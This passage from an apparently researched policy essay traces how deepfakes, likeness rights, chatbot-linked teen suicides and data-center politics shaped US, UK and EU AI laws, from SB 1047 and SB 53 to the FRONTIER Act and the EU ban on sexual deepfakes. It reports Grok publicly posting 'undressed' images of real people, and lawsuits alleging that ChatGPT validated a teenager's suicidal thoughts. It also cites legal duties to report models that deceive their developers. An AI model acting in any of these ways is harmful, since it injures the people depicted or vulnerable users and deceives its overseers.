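SAG-AFTRA was not on the committee's list of supporters in June, but it wrote to Newsom in September, after both houses had voted. The Verge's *Actors union and women's groups push Gavin Newsom to sign AI safety bill* (2024) reported that the union described the bill's safeguards against cyberattacks and biological weapons, cited the stolen likenesses and fake pornography its own members had suffered, and called SB 1047 a "measured first step". The National Organization for Women, which had campaigned against sexual deepfakes, also supported the bill, arguing that the dangers experts warned of would fall disproportionately on vulnerable groups, including women.

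On September 24 more than 125 actors, directors, musicians and other entertainment figures published a letter thanking Newsom for signing two digital replica bills a week earlier. They also urged him to sign SB 1047, which they said was "about protecting everyone", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Mark Hamill, Jane Fonda, J.J. Abrams urge Gov. Newsom to sign AI safety bill* (2024). They said that grave threats from AI were no longer science fiction, citing a letter from more than 110 current and former employees of AI companies, who warned that the most powerful models might soon make biological weapons easier to obtain.

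Not all of the bill's celebrity supporters accepted the argument about losing control. The comedian Adam Conover said that much of the talk about a robot uprising was nonsense and marketing, but that the industry's billionaires were creating real risks. Jason George, an actor on SAG-AFTRA's board, compared Geoffrey Hinton to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. According to The Verge's *Hollywood is coming out in force for California's AI safety bill*, the bill was the first AI bill the union had campaigned for that didn't directly concern its own industry. The union was following 18 other AI bills that year, mainly about replicas, deepfakes and copyright.

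So the artists were willing to back a proposal about severe risk once somebody had drafted one, as the climate organiser had suggested to Barnett. But the legislature had already voted, so their support could only influence Newsom. He had told the Los Angeles Times that on bills like this one it mattered how persuasive the last caller had been, so lobbying might still have swayed him. The signatories included well-known supporters of his, among them the director J.J. Abrams, who had given $32,400 to his 2022 campaign. *SB 1047 was vetoed but public commentary now can assist*, a post by the bill's supporters, reports more than 180 artists in the coalition and over 4,000 calls to the governor's office in September. Newsom vetoed the bill five days after the letter. Overriding him would have taken two-thirds of each house, which meant 54 votes in the Assembly, where the bill had won 48.

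Some of the celebrities suspected that Newsom had signed the replica bills with such fanfare to make it easier to veto SB 1047. The Verge heard this from one anonymous person in touch with them, and nobody has shown that he planned it. He could have signed the replica bills because they were popular, but signing them also let him show that he had listened to actors about AI, which must have made the veto less awkward. This worry is more specific than the claim that visible harms distract from severe ones. The artists asked for both kinds of bill, but a governor could easily satisfy their narrower demand first.

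### Newsom's reasons for the veto

Newsom objected to how SB 1047 picked out dangerous models. But he also wrote that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe", as Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047 that aims to prevent AI disasters* reported.

One of Governor Newsom's objections to SB 1047 was that it covered only large, expensive models. He said smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the law could give people a false sense of security. This was reasonable, since Biden's executive order had set a much lower computing threshold for models trained on biological data, and SB 1047 had nothing comparable. State officials could have changed the bill's computing threshold from 2027, but only the legislature could have lowered the $100 million minimum training cost.

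Newsom also complained that the bill took no account of whether a system was deployed in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), he thought it would apply stringent standards to even basic functions if a large system performed them. Regulating systems by how they are used suits software that screens job applicants or decides who gets a loan, where the harm depends on the use. It works badly for severe risks, because a model that can help someone make a weapon is dangerous even if its developer sells it as a writing assistant.

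Newsom wrote that any California law must rest on "empirical evidence and science", Legal Dive reported, but he didn't specify what would count as evidence. If it means past disasters, the requirement contradicts his own refusal to wait for one. If it includes tests of what models can do, SB 1047 would have produced some by requiring developers to run tests and record them in enough detail for outsiders to repeat. In a statement published by California Senate District 11, Wiener rejected the suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis. He also complained that Newsom had faulted it both for going too far and for not going far enough.

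Newsom's stated reasons for the veto may not have been the decisive ones. At a technology conference before the veto, he asked which AI risks were "demonstrable" and which were "hypothetical", but he also said that California dominated AI and that he wanted to keep it that way. The Office of the Governor of California's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) similarly begins its argument by stating that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies are in California. His signing of SB 53 a year later is better evidence, because that bill uses the same computing threshold as SB 1047 and also ignores where a model is deployed. It differs mainly in the burden it places on developers.

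### How SB 53 passed without a disaster

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that AI experts would help the state design safeguards. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had opposed SB 1047, was one of the resulting group's three leaders. In its final report, in June 2025, the group recommended more openness from developers, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and outside assessment of models. It also argued that policymakers could use tests, simulations and historical experience as well as observed harm, since people don't need to see a nuclear weapon explode to know what it would do. The group added that evidence of risks from weapons and loss of control had grown since its draft that March.

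This answer to Newsom's demand came from experts he had chosen. It also avoided the bias towards dangers that already have victims, which Casper and colleagues had warned about. Wiener had introduced SB 53 early in 2025 as a smaller bill on whistleblowers and public computing. In July, weeks after the final report, he added rules for frontier developers that drew on its recommendations. Newsom signed the bill on September 29, exactly a year after the veto.

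| | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 (in force since January 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs | Over 10^26 operations, with the fullest duties above $500 million in annual revenue |
| Safety plan | Publish and follow one that meets a duty of reasonable care | Publish and follow one, largely on the company's own terms |
| Release | Forbidden if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remains | Allowed after the developer publishes a report on the model |
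| Shutdown capability | Required | Not required |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | Not required |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of training computing costs, then 30% | $1 million for each violation |

SB 53 still imposes legal duties on frontier developers concerning severe risks. Once a large company publishes a safety plan, the state can penalise it for breaking the plan or lying about it. The company must also send the state regular summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from using its models internally, which matters because a model can be dangerous before it is released. But a $1 million penalty is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue, and the law does not stop a company from releasing a model it knows is dangerous.

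SB 53 passed in large part because it was easy for developers to comply with. The biggest developers already published safety plans, partly because of commitments they had made to Biden, and the EU's Code of Practice called for similar documents. Anthropic endorsed the bill before the final vote. Legislating from a theoretical argument is much easier when the law mostly requires what companies say they already do.

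Visible harm from social media, an older technology, played some part. In StateScoop's *Advocacy groups urge Newsom to sign California's AI bill*, a coalition of campaign groups argued that regulators had failed to act when social media emerged. The comparison gave legislators a familiar example of what happens when governments wait, and it didn't depend on anyone having been harmed by a frontier model. However, two of the women's groups that supported SB 1047 had made the same comparison in 2024, and the bill still failed.

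SB 1047, the failed bill that preceded SB 53, was probably the main reason SB 53 came about. Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 despite support from large majorities and had promised a better bill, so he needed something to sign. Hollywood may have added to the pressure on him, but Hinton, the AI companies' own employees and both houses of the legislature also did. Without SB 1047, there would probably have been no expert report in 2025 either.

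### New York, Illinois and the return of audits

New York's legislature passed its own bill on frontier AI models, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. Its original text banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, much as SB 1047 had. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after negotiating changes that removed the ban and brought the rest closer to SB 53. The law still gives developers just 72 hours to report an incident and creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee them. It takes effect in January 2027.

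The release ban has therefore failed twice, each time after the legislature had approved it and sent the bill to the governor. Aud​it requirements have done better. Illinois enacted SB 315 on July 6, 2026, which requires annual audits from 2028, a duty that was in SB 1047 but that California left out of SB 53. The public had not yet heard about that month's intrusions by AI agents, so public reaction to them cannot explain why Illinois enacted the law.

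California returned to the subject in September 2026 with SB 813 and AB 1405. Both bills dated from early 2025, so the intrusions may have helped their timing but weren't the source of the ideas. As introduced, SB 813 would have let the state designate private bodies to certify AI models, and would have given developers of certified models a defence against some injury lawsuits. That defence is a drawback, because a lax certifier could protect a careless developer. AB 1405 would originally have created a public register of AI auditors and a way to report misconduct. Neither proposal was likely to attract much public interest. But an audit requirement does little good if companies can choose auditors who depend on their goodwill, and states will need competent auditors before Illinois's first deadline.

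All of these laws are exposed to preemption by Congress, which has already tried once to stop states from regulating AI.

### Utah's attempt to join the two causes

Some supporters of SB 1047 cared about deepfakes, but the bill dealt only with severe risks. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah and a former Google sales manager, put both subjects into one bill in 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) describes his HB 286, which used California's computing threshold and reserved its heaviest duties for developers earning at least $500 million a year. Those companies would have had to publish a safety plan. If they ran a chatbot with a million monthly users that children could foreseeably reach, they would also have needed a child protection plan. The bill gave them 15 days to report safety incidents to the state and gave whistleblowers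 a right to sue.

On February 12 the White House told the Utah Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286 and considered it "unfixable". The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate.

The child protection plan may have helped in committee, but a unanimous early vote is weak evidence of that, because SB 1047 passed its first Senate vote 32–1 with no provisions for children. Sponsors of a combined bill need concern about children to hold legislators' support once powerful opponents arrive. It failed to do so in Utah, even with a Republican sponsor in a Republican legislature.

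Combining frontier rules and child protection in one bill, as Utah did, may have hurt the child-protection half. California kept them separate and enacted both in 2025, SB 53 for frontier models and SB 243 for companion chatbots. But California is a Democratic state with less reason to defer to Trump, which could also explain the different outcome. Federal proposals to stop states from regulating frontier developers usually leave room for child protection. The FRONTIER Act, now before the House of Representatives, would bar state rules on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting while preserving rules that protect minors. If Congress passed it with that bar intact, a combined law like Utah's could lose its frontier provisions and keep its child protections.

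In June, Fiefia beat a sitting state senator in the Republican primary with 69.5% of the vote. Nothing suggests that voters chose him for his AI bill, but opposing the White House on it evidently did not ruin his political career. He will be in the Utah Senate, where HB 286 died, when the legislature meets in 2027.

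## The failed federal ban on state AI laws

SB 53 and the similar laws in New York and Illinois depend on Congress leaving states free to regulate AI. In the summer of 2025, Congress nearly ended that freedom with a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, which Republican leaders had put into President Trump's main tax and spending bill. The Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1 after Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, objected on behalf of musicians and children. This vote is the best evidence that artists have protected AI safety policy, though their own demands were unrelated to it.

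### How the moratorium collapsed

At a hearing in May, Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, suggested a federal ban on state AI laws. Sam Altman told him that OpenAI could hardly imagine complying with 50 different sets of rules, and supporters said a patchwork of state laws would hold American firms back against China. The proposal began as an outright ban but later became a funding condition under which states that kept regulating AI would lose federal subsidies for broadband and AI infrastructure.

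Opposition grew through June. Blackburn (2025), in *On AI, Congress Just Provided a Huge Win for Children*, counted 37 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors against the moratorium. In the last full week of the month, a group of parents whose children had died after online harms asked senators to remove it. One of them, Megan Garcia, was suing the maker of a chatbot over her son's suicide. The end came within four days:

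- June 28 and 29: Cruz spent the weekend negotiating with Blackburn, one of four Republican senators who had vocally opposed the moratorium from the start.
- June 30: The two senators announced a deal. The moratorium would last five years instead of ten and exempt state laws on child safety and on people's images and likenesses, including Tennessee's ELVIS Act against voice cloning. By that night Blackburn had abandoned the deal and joined Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, in an amendment to remove the whole provision.
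- July 1: The Senate voted at about 4:30 in the morning, according to EPIC's *Senate Overwhelmingly Votes to Strike AI State Law Moratorium* (2025). Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who opposed the wider bill, voted to keep the moratorium.

The margin exaggerates how unpopular the moratorium was. Cruz voted to remove it once he had lost, and he said the compromise could have "passed easily" if Blackburn had stuck to it (Brown and O'Brien, 2025, *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*). He had an obvious reason to blame her, but the vote count partly supports him. Republicans held 53 of the 100 seats, so Democrats needed four Republican votes to strike the provision, and Blackburn was one of only four outspoken Republican opponents. Susan Collins of Maine co-sponsored the amendment, so Democrats may have had a vote to spare, but probably not many.

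### How much credit artists deserve

Blackburn gave artists a large share of the credit. In her speech before the vote, she complained that Congress had passed neither online privacy rules nor the NO FAKES Act, while states were protecting children and "our entertainers". A week later she said she was worried about copyright infringement, unauthorised copies of people's voices and likenesses, and AI-generated sexual abuse material. The ELVIS Act was the first state law she mentioned. Tennessee's music industry had given her a popular law to defend, and she defended it before most of her party had taken a side.

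But she had already agreed to the compromise, which exempted the ELVIS Act, so something else must have changed her mind on June 30. She said there were "problems with the language", and critics had spent the day pointing out that the exemptions covered only laws that did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2025) objected that a law against AI voice cloning necessarily burdens AI more than other things. A company could therefore have argued in court that the exemptions did not cover the ELVIS Act or laws protecting children, even though they were meant to.

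Cantwell called the deal "Section 230 on steroids", after the federal law that shields online platforms from many lawsuits over what their users post. Andrews, in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through*, also reports that the Center for Democracy and Technology warned the wording could invite a flood of lawsuits and create a new patchwork of rules.

If Blackburn withdrew because the faulty wording still left the ELVIS Act at risk, musicians' interests were part of her reason. But child-safety groups had the same reason to object, as did bereaved parents, whom few senators would want to oppose in public. The governors and attorneys general were defending their states' powers over everything from consumer fraud to stalking by drone. When Public Citizen, a consumer group, later listed those who had defeated the moratorium, it named Democrats, Republicans,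 social conservatives, parents' rights groups, medical professionals and child-protection groups, but not artists.

Artists deserve limited credit for the moratorium's defeat. They probably helped make Blackburn an early opponent, and her opposition forced Cruz to bargain. But the deal shows that the moratorium's supporters were willing to satisfy musicians separately and still override most other state AI laws. They failed partly because they drafted the exemption badly. A better-drafted one might have satisfied the artists and left the frontier AI laws with one fewer defender.

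The link to SB 53 is even weaker. Newsom signed the bill 90 days after the Senate vote, and Scott Wiener had added its rules for frontier developers later in July, when the threat from Congress had receded. This timing is consistent with the vote having made the law easier to pass. But the moratorium worked by withholding money, so California could have enacted SB 53 and given up the subsidies. Newsom opposed the moratorium and wanted a frontier bill to sign, though losing federal money would have given him a defensible reason for a second veto. The Senate vote removed an obstacle to SB 53, and artists were one of several groups that helped bring about that vote.

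Blackburn's later conduct also suggests that safety advocates can't count on this alliance. Even in July 2025 she wanted to keep state laws only until Congress passed preemptive laws of its own. In March 2026 she was promoting a bill that combined preemption with protections for "children, creators, conservatives, and communities" (Lennett, 2026, *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation*). Both times she was willing to give up state laws in return for federal protection of the groups she cared about.

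### Lawsuits and money instead of a statute

Republican leaders tried again that November. Trump and Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, wanted to put a ban in the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential, according to Common Dreams' *Trump Calls for GOP to Ram Through AI Regulation Ban* (2025). Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that this attempt also failed.

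On December 11 Trump signed Executive Order 14365. A president can't repeal a state law, so the order relies on lawsuits and funding restrictions. It told the attorney general to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for any money in a $42.5 billion federal broadband programme that isn't needed to build networks. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement arguing that existing federal law already overrides some state AI laws. The privacy group EPIC answered that the commission has no such power. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes both moves. Neither seems to have produced a court ruling by late November.

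Opponents of state AI laws can still have an effect without a federal ban. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI sued over Colorado's 2024 AI Act, which dealt mainly with discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Colorado replaced the Act with a weaker law based on giving people notice. The Colorado case shows that addressing a present harm doesn't automatically protect a law. People rejected for jobs by software seldom know it, and they have no equivalent of Nashville's music industry or of parents willing to testify.

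In a framework for federal legislation published on March 20, 2026, the White House asked Congress to override state AI laws that "impose undue burdens", much the same test that had caused the 2025 deal to fail. This time the administration offered more in exchange. It proposed federal protection against unauthorised digital replicas, which would have given performers much of what they wanted on likeness. States could still enforce general laws that protect children and consumers, and they would keep their zoning powers, including the power to decide where companies may put AI infrastructure. The framework offered illustrators nothing on training, leaving the question of training on copyrighted work to the courts. The White House also opposed creating a new federal body to write rules for AI.

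### Section 9(b) of the FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, offered more in return for preemption. Their draft of June 4, 2026, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would have imposed federal safety duties on frontier developers. For three years it would also have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, while leaving states to regulate how people use them. Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft would also have overridden AB 2013, a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data.

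This time, artists and safety advocates both stood to lose from the same clause. It would have overridden state laws on AI development, including AB 2013 and SB 53, but not likeness laws, which concern how people use AI. The most prominent objections came from safety groups, unions and consumer groups. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation said the draft turned a floor into a ceiling, meaning that states could no longer go beyond it. In a letter, 203 lawmakers from 42 states warned that the industry would use the clause in court against other state laws, Broadband Breakfast reported. The leaders of a House Democratic commission on AI said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue" (Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*).

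The draft's sponsors then split it into separate bills, and on July 23 they introduced the part on severe risks as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. The bill borrows heavily from California's SB 53, including the threshold of 10^26 operations and the duty to report a model that deceives its own developer. But it goes further than SB 53 or any other American law on frontier models. The biggest developers would have to hire independent verification organisations, licensed by the Commerce Department, to assess their safety measures continuously. The Commerce Secretary could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A first suspension order would last at most 45 days, and later ones would need a fresh finding every 90 days. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and doing so wilfully could lead to prison.

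Under the standard for those assessments, mitigation is "acceptable" if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A developer that promised enough benefits could therefore justify a risk far above the ceiling Price took from aviation.

U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets out the limits on states in section 9. Section 9(b) would stop them from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas:

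1. disclosing how they assess and manage catastrophic risks;
2. submitting to outside audits or verification of that work;
3. reporting safety incidents to government.

These are the main duties in SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, and the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names all three as targets. Under section 9(c), states could still enforce general laws that don't single out AI developers, regulate the people and businesses that use AI, protect minors, and set rules for their own governments' use of AI. AB 2013 would apparently survive as well, because section 9(b) covers disclosures about training only when they relate to catastrophic risk. The narrower bill thus removed artists' reason for opposing the June draft alongside safety groups.

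Section 9(b)'s limits on states also protect any company that builds an AI model, while the federal duties that would replace state law apply only to developers above the computing threshold. A small firm with a dangerous biological model would have no federal duty to report an accident, and a state could not impose one. Newsom had complained of the same gap in SB 1047. Officials could raise the bill's thresholds by regulation but not lower them.

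But the three areas don't obviously include a ban on releasing dangerous models, such as the one in SB 1047. A state might still be able to enact one, though it would certainly face a lawsuit.

On November 19, 2026, Trahan published a summary of changes that would make the federal law a minimum standard instead of a maximum, so that it would override only weaker state laws. The new version would also add audits and disclosures for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors with little human involvement. Trahan has not released the full text, and Obernolte has not agreed to the changes.

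| Federal proposal | State laws it would spare | State laws on frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| Original moratorium, 2025 | Few or none on AI | Blocked for ten years |
| Cruz and Blackburn's deal, June 2025 | Child safety and likeness, unless too burdensome | States that kept them would lose subsidies for five years |
| White House framework, March 2026 | General laws, child protection, zoning | Overridden if they impose "undue burdens" |
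| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Rules on the use of AI, civil rights, copyright | Replaced by federal rules for three years |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | General laws, rules on users, protection of minors | Barred in the three areas above |
| Trahan's revision, November 2026 | Text not yet published | Stronger ones survive |

After the first proposal, children's advocates kept at least some protection in every one whose terms are public, while the state frontier laws had none until Trahan's revision. This pattern fits lawmakers wanting to preempt as much as they could without angering organised groups. It is the clearest American evidence that laws addressing visible harms can get exemptions while laws on severe risks remain exposed to preemption. But the FRONTIER Act also weakens the case that preemption is a pure loss for safety, since a national power to stop a dangerous model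 could be worth more than three state reporting laws if the federal government were willing to use it.

A federal floor would be harder to apply than it looks, because a state might require faster incident reports but weaker audits, and somebody would have to decide whether its law was more protective overall. A floor would also give the industry less preemption than it wants. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports the trade group's estimate that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Nearly all of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, based on the group's assumptions.

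### Data centers and the 2026 midterms

Trahan's revision came 16 days after Democrats won both houses of Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that they will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Safety groups, unions and state lawmakers had been attacking the ceiling since June, but a Democratic majority gave Trahan less need to keep a Republican co-author happy.

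The elections also made data centers a national issue. In *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, Nazzaro and Frazin report an NBC exit poll in which 23% of voters called data centers "crucial" to their vote for Congress, another 33% called them a "major" factor, and 76% said they would oppose a new one in their community. Lau and colleagues describe the same result as being about AI and data centers together, and see it as a mandate to address AI policy.

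That reads too much into it, because a voter angry about her electricity bill and one afraid of losing control of AI could both have called data centers crucial. A survey of 1,000 adults in August is a better guide, since it asked people to explain their views of data centers in their own words. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), by the researchers who ran the survey, found that 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% the cost of utilities. Only 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI and its industry, and that group included people with many different worries. Even Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the safety group Alliance for Secure AI, attributed the vote to energy prices, fear of losing jobs and anger at "Big Tech oligarchs".

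The two kinds of concern overlap. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that most voters thought AI did more harm than good, and that these voters opposed local data centers. But most Republicans also opposed them and still voted Republican. The August survey found that opponents were more likely to back Democrats even after controlling for party and ideology, which is consistent with some effect on votes but doesn't prove one. CBS News (2026) reported that the cost of living and disapproval of Trump mattered more.

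Voters approved 40 of 41 ballot measures restricting data centers or related construction, including one in Ohio that bans building data centers outright. Unlike the artists' victories, these measures affect the supply of computing power. If enough states followed Ohio, training the largest models could become slower and more expensive. For now, companies can build elsewhere, and a construction ban doesn't require anyone to test a model. Legislators could also satisfy these voters with zoning rules and cheaper electricity, much as Newsom signed the replica bills but vetoed SB 1047.

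In a separate sign of interest in dangerous models, more than two dozen House members from both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in November. It plans to help write bills and to advise Congress when AI systems malfunction. Democrats also took full control of six more state governments, which could add their own rules where a federal floor allowed it. The floor itself will still be hard to pass. If the bill has to start again in January, the 56 Democratic senators will be four votes short of ending a filibuster. Trump could also veto it, and Democrats are well short of the two-thirds majority needed in each house to override him.

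## Sexual deepfakes and chatbots in teenage suicides

Since the 2025 moratorium collapsed, federal proposals to override state AI laws have generally spared laws that protect children. Fake sexual images and chatbots implicated in teenagers' suicides helped make such laws hard to oppose, because the victims are identifiable and hardly anyone defends the conduct. If visible harm can produce rules for the most capable models, these harms should produce them.

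### From two high schools to the Take It Down Act

In October 2023, boys at high schools in Aledo, Texas, and Westfield, New Jersey, used AI to make fake nude images of girls they knew. Two of the girls, Elliston Berry and Francesca Mani, both 14, later campaigned for a federal law. Berry's family spent months trying to get Snapchat to remove the images of her, and succeeded only after Senator Ted Cruz's office stepped in.

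Cruz and the Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar introduced the Take It Down Act in June 2024, eight months after the incidents. The House passed it 409–2 the following April, and Trump signed it on May 19, 2025, 19 months after the incidents. Platforms had a year to prepare before the FTC, the federal consumer protection agency, began enforcing the platforms' duties under the act in May 2026, 31 months after the incidents (FTC 2026).

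The U.S. *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) makes it a crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person without consent, whether the image is real or a "digital forgery". The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the victim is a minor. Platforms must remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies.

These duties fall on users and platforms, not on companies that only supply the image generator. Someone who makes a fake and shows it to nobody doesn't commit the new publication offence, though the Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* notes that the law doesn't define "publish".

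Cruz also suggested the federal ban on state AI laws in the same month that Trump signed Cruz's deepfake act. He evidently saw no conflict between punishing people who publish fake nudes and freeing AI developers from state rules, so a legislator's vote on one doesn't reliably predict their vote on the other.

### Grok and the European ban

In late December 2025, users of X started asking Grok, the chatbot built into Elon Musk's social network, to undress people in photographs, and Grok posted the results publicly. Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok* (2026) describes how the research group AI Forensics studied posts from the week ending January 1. More than half of the images showed people in "minimal attire". Of these, 81% appeared to show women and 2% people aged 18 or younger, as classified by another AI model. Showing someone in minimal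 attire isn't necessarily illegal, so the figures don't show how many images broke the law.

Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, contacted X on January 5 and opened a formal investigation on January 12 (Mann, 2026, *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes*). It could move that fast because Parliament had passed the Online Safety Act in 2023. The Data Act of June 2025, from which the Commons had removed Kidron's disclosure duty, also made it an offence to create or request a sexual deepfake of an adult, but the government did not bring that offence into force until February 2026.

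Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. X limited its image tools to paying subscribers on January 9, and five days later said it would stop Grok from putting real people into revealing clothing. X had changed its product within about three weeks, before any regulator fined it. The formal process was much slower, and Ofcom (2026) was still publishing updates on its investigation in October.

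In the EU, the scandal helped add a ban on sexual deepfakes to the AI Act. The Commission's November 2025 proposal to amend the act contained no such ban, but the Council and the Parliament each added one in March 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The Next Web's *EU lawmakers deal to ban AI non-consensual intimate deepfakes* (2026) credits the scandal and a group of 57 members of the Parliament for the ban. Negotiators agreed on a text on May 7, about four months after the scandal broke. The EU adopted the law in July, and the ban began to apply on December 2, eleven months after the scandal broke.

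According to Euronews (2026), the EU had previously treated these images mainly as a problem of content, privacy and transparency. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the Parliament who helped design the ban, said he wanted to tackle the technology instead of reprimanding platforms, according to Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026).

The resulting ban puts real duties on developers. Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the text, which forbids a company to put an AI system on the market in two situations:

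1. The system's intended purpose is to make intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material.
2. Such output is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification, and the system lacks adequate safeguards to prevent it and to correct misuse.

A user breaks the law only by setting out to make the material. The second situation covers general-purpose image generators, including those of the biggest developers. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) lists possible safeguards, such as cleaning the training data, training a model to refuse, and filtering its output. The safeguards must match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the abuse or sufficiently reduce its likelihood, even when users try to get around them.

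The EU had thus enacted the kind of condition on release that American governors had rejected for severe risks. Violating it carries a maximum fine of 7% of worldwide turnover, compared with 3% for neglecting the AI Act's duties on systemic risk. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that victims can also complain to the authorities or go to court. The public has no formal way to complain that a frontier model is badly tested.

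The ban passed as part of a law meant to lighten the AI Act. European Parliament's *AI Act* quotes Arba Kokalari, one of the two lead negotiators, telling entrepreneurs that "we are pressing the pause button on the AI Act". EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), from a network of digital rights groups, criticizes the delay to the high-risk rules for leaving people without important safeguards for longer. The ban's popularity may have made that delay easier to vote for. But the delay did not affect the duties on frontier models, so deepfakes did not displace safety policy here.

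### Two deaths and the chatbot laws

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with a character on Character.AI, a service for talking to invented personalities. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that ChatGPT had validated his suicidal thoughts and drawn him away from his family.

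These are the families' claims, and suicide rarely has a single cause. OpenAI denied responsibility for Adam's death. Garcia had sued both Character.AI and Google, and they agreed to settle with her in January 2026, before any trial.

The lawsuits could matter for severe risks because they treat a chatbot as a product with a defective design. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of Garcia's case to proceed on that basis. She also declined to rule at that stage that the chatbot's words were protected speech. The case settled, so no higher court will review her ruling, but other plaintiffs can still cite it.

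The Raines' complaint dealt more directly with how a frontier developer works. It alleged that OpenAI had cut months of planned safety testing for its GPT-4o model to one week to launch before a Google product, and it asked for regular audits by an independent monitor. Unlike copyright plaintiffs, these parents have a reason to demand documents about safety testing.

Officials responded within weeks of the Raines' suit. On September 11, 2025, the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI's owner, to explain how they tested chatbots for harm to children before and after release. The orders were for a study, which can lead to enforcement but doesn't create new duties. On September 16, Garcia and Adam's father, Matthew Raine, testified before a Senate subcommittee.

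California acted faster than Congress. Governor Newsom signed SB 243 on October 13, nearly 20 months after Sewell's death and seven weeks after the Raines sued. State Senator Steve Padilla had introduced the bill in January 2025, before Adam died, so his case may explain some of the attention the bill received, but it did not prompt the bill.

SB 243 covers companion chatbots, meaning those able to meet a user's social needs. Operators must have a published protocol for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, including referral to crisis services. If they know a user is a minor, they must remind the user every three hours that the chatbot is a machine and that it's time to take a break, and they must take reasonable steps to prevent the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images. From July 2027 they must also report each year how often they referred users to crisis services.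 People injured by a violation can sue. A similar but narrower New York law took effect in November 2025.

On the day he signed SB 243, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, which would have barred companies from offering children companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of harms such as encouraging self-harm. He said the bill might amount to a total ban for minors. He had similarly vetoed SB 1047 and later signed the less strict SB 53. Newsom rejected AB 1064's condition on release even though there were grieving parents and anyone could try the chatbots, which suggests that the lack of visible victims was not the only reason SB 1047 failed.

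The companies made some changes that no law required. OpenAI introduced parental controls about a month after the Raines sued. In October 2025 it said it would add emotional reliance on the chatbot to its standard tests for new models. Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters that November, 21 months after Sewell's death. OpenAI's decision to expand its tests is a modest example of visible harm changing what a frontier developer tests before release. However, the addition covered another present harm and did not improve testing for loss of control.

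Mondaq's *Ofcom's Investigations Into AI Platforms* (2026) explained in January that Britain's Online Safety Act did not cover chatbots that let users interact only with the chatbot itself, did not search multiple websites or databases, and could not produce pornography. A companion chatbot that encouraged self-harm could therefore fall outside the Act.

### Self-driving crashes and deepfakes

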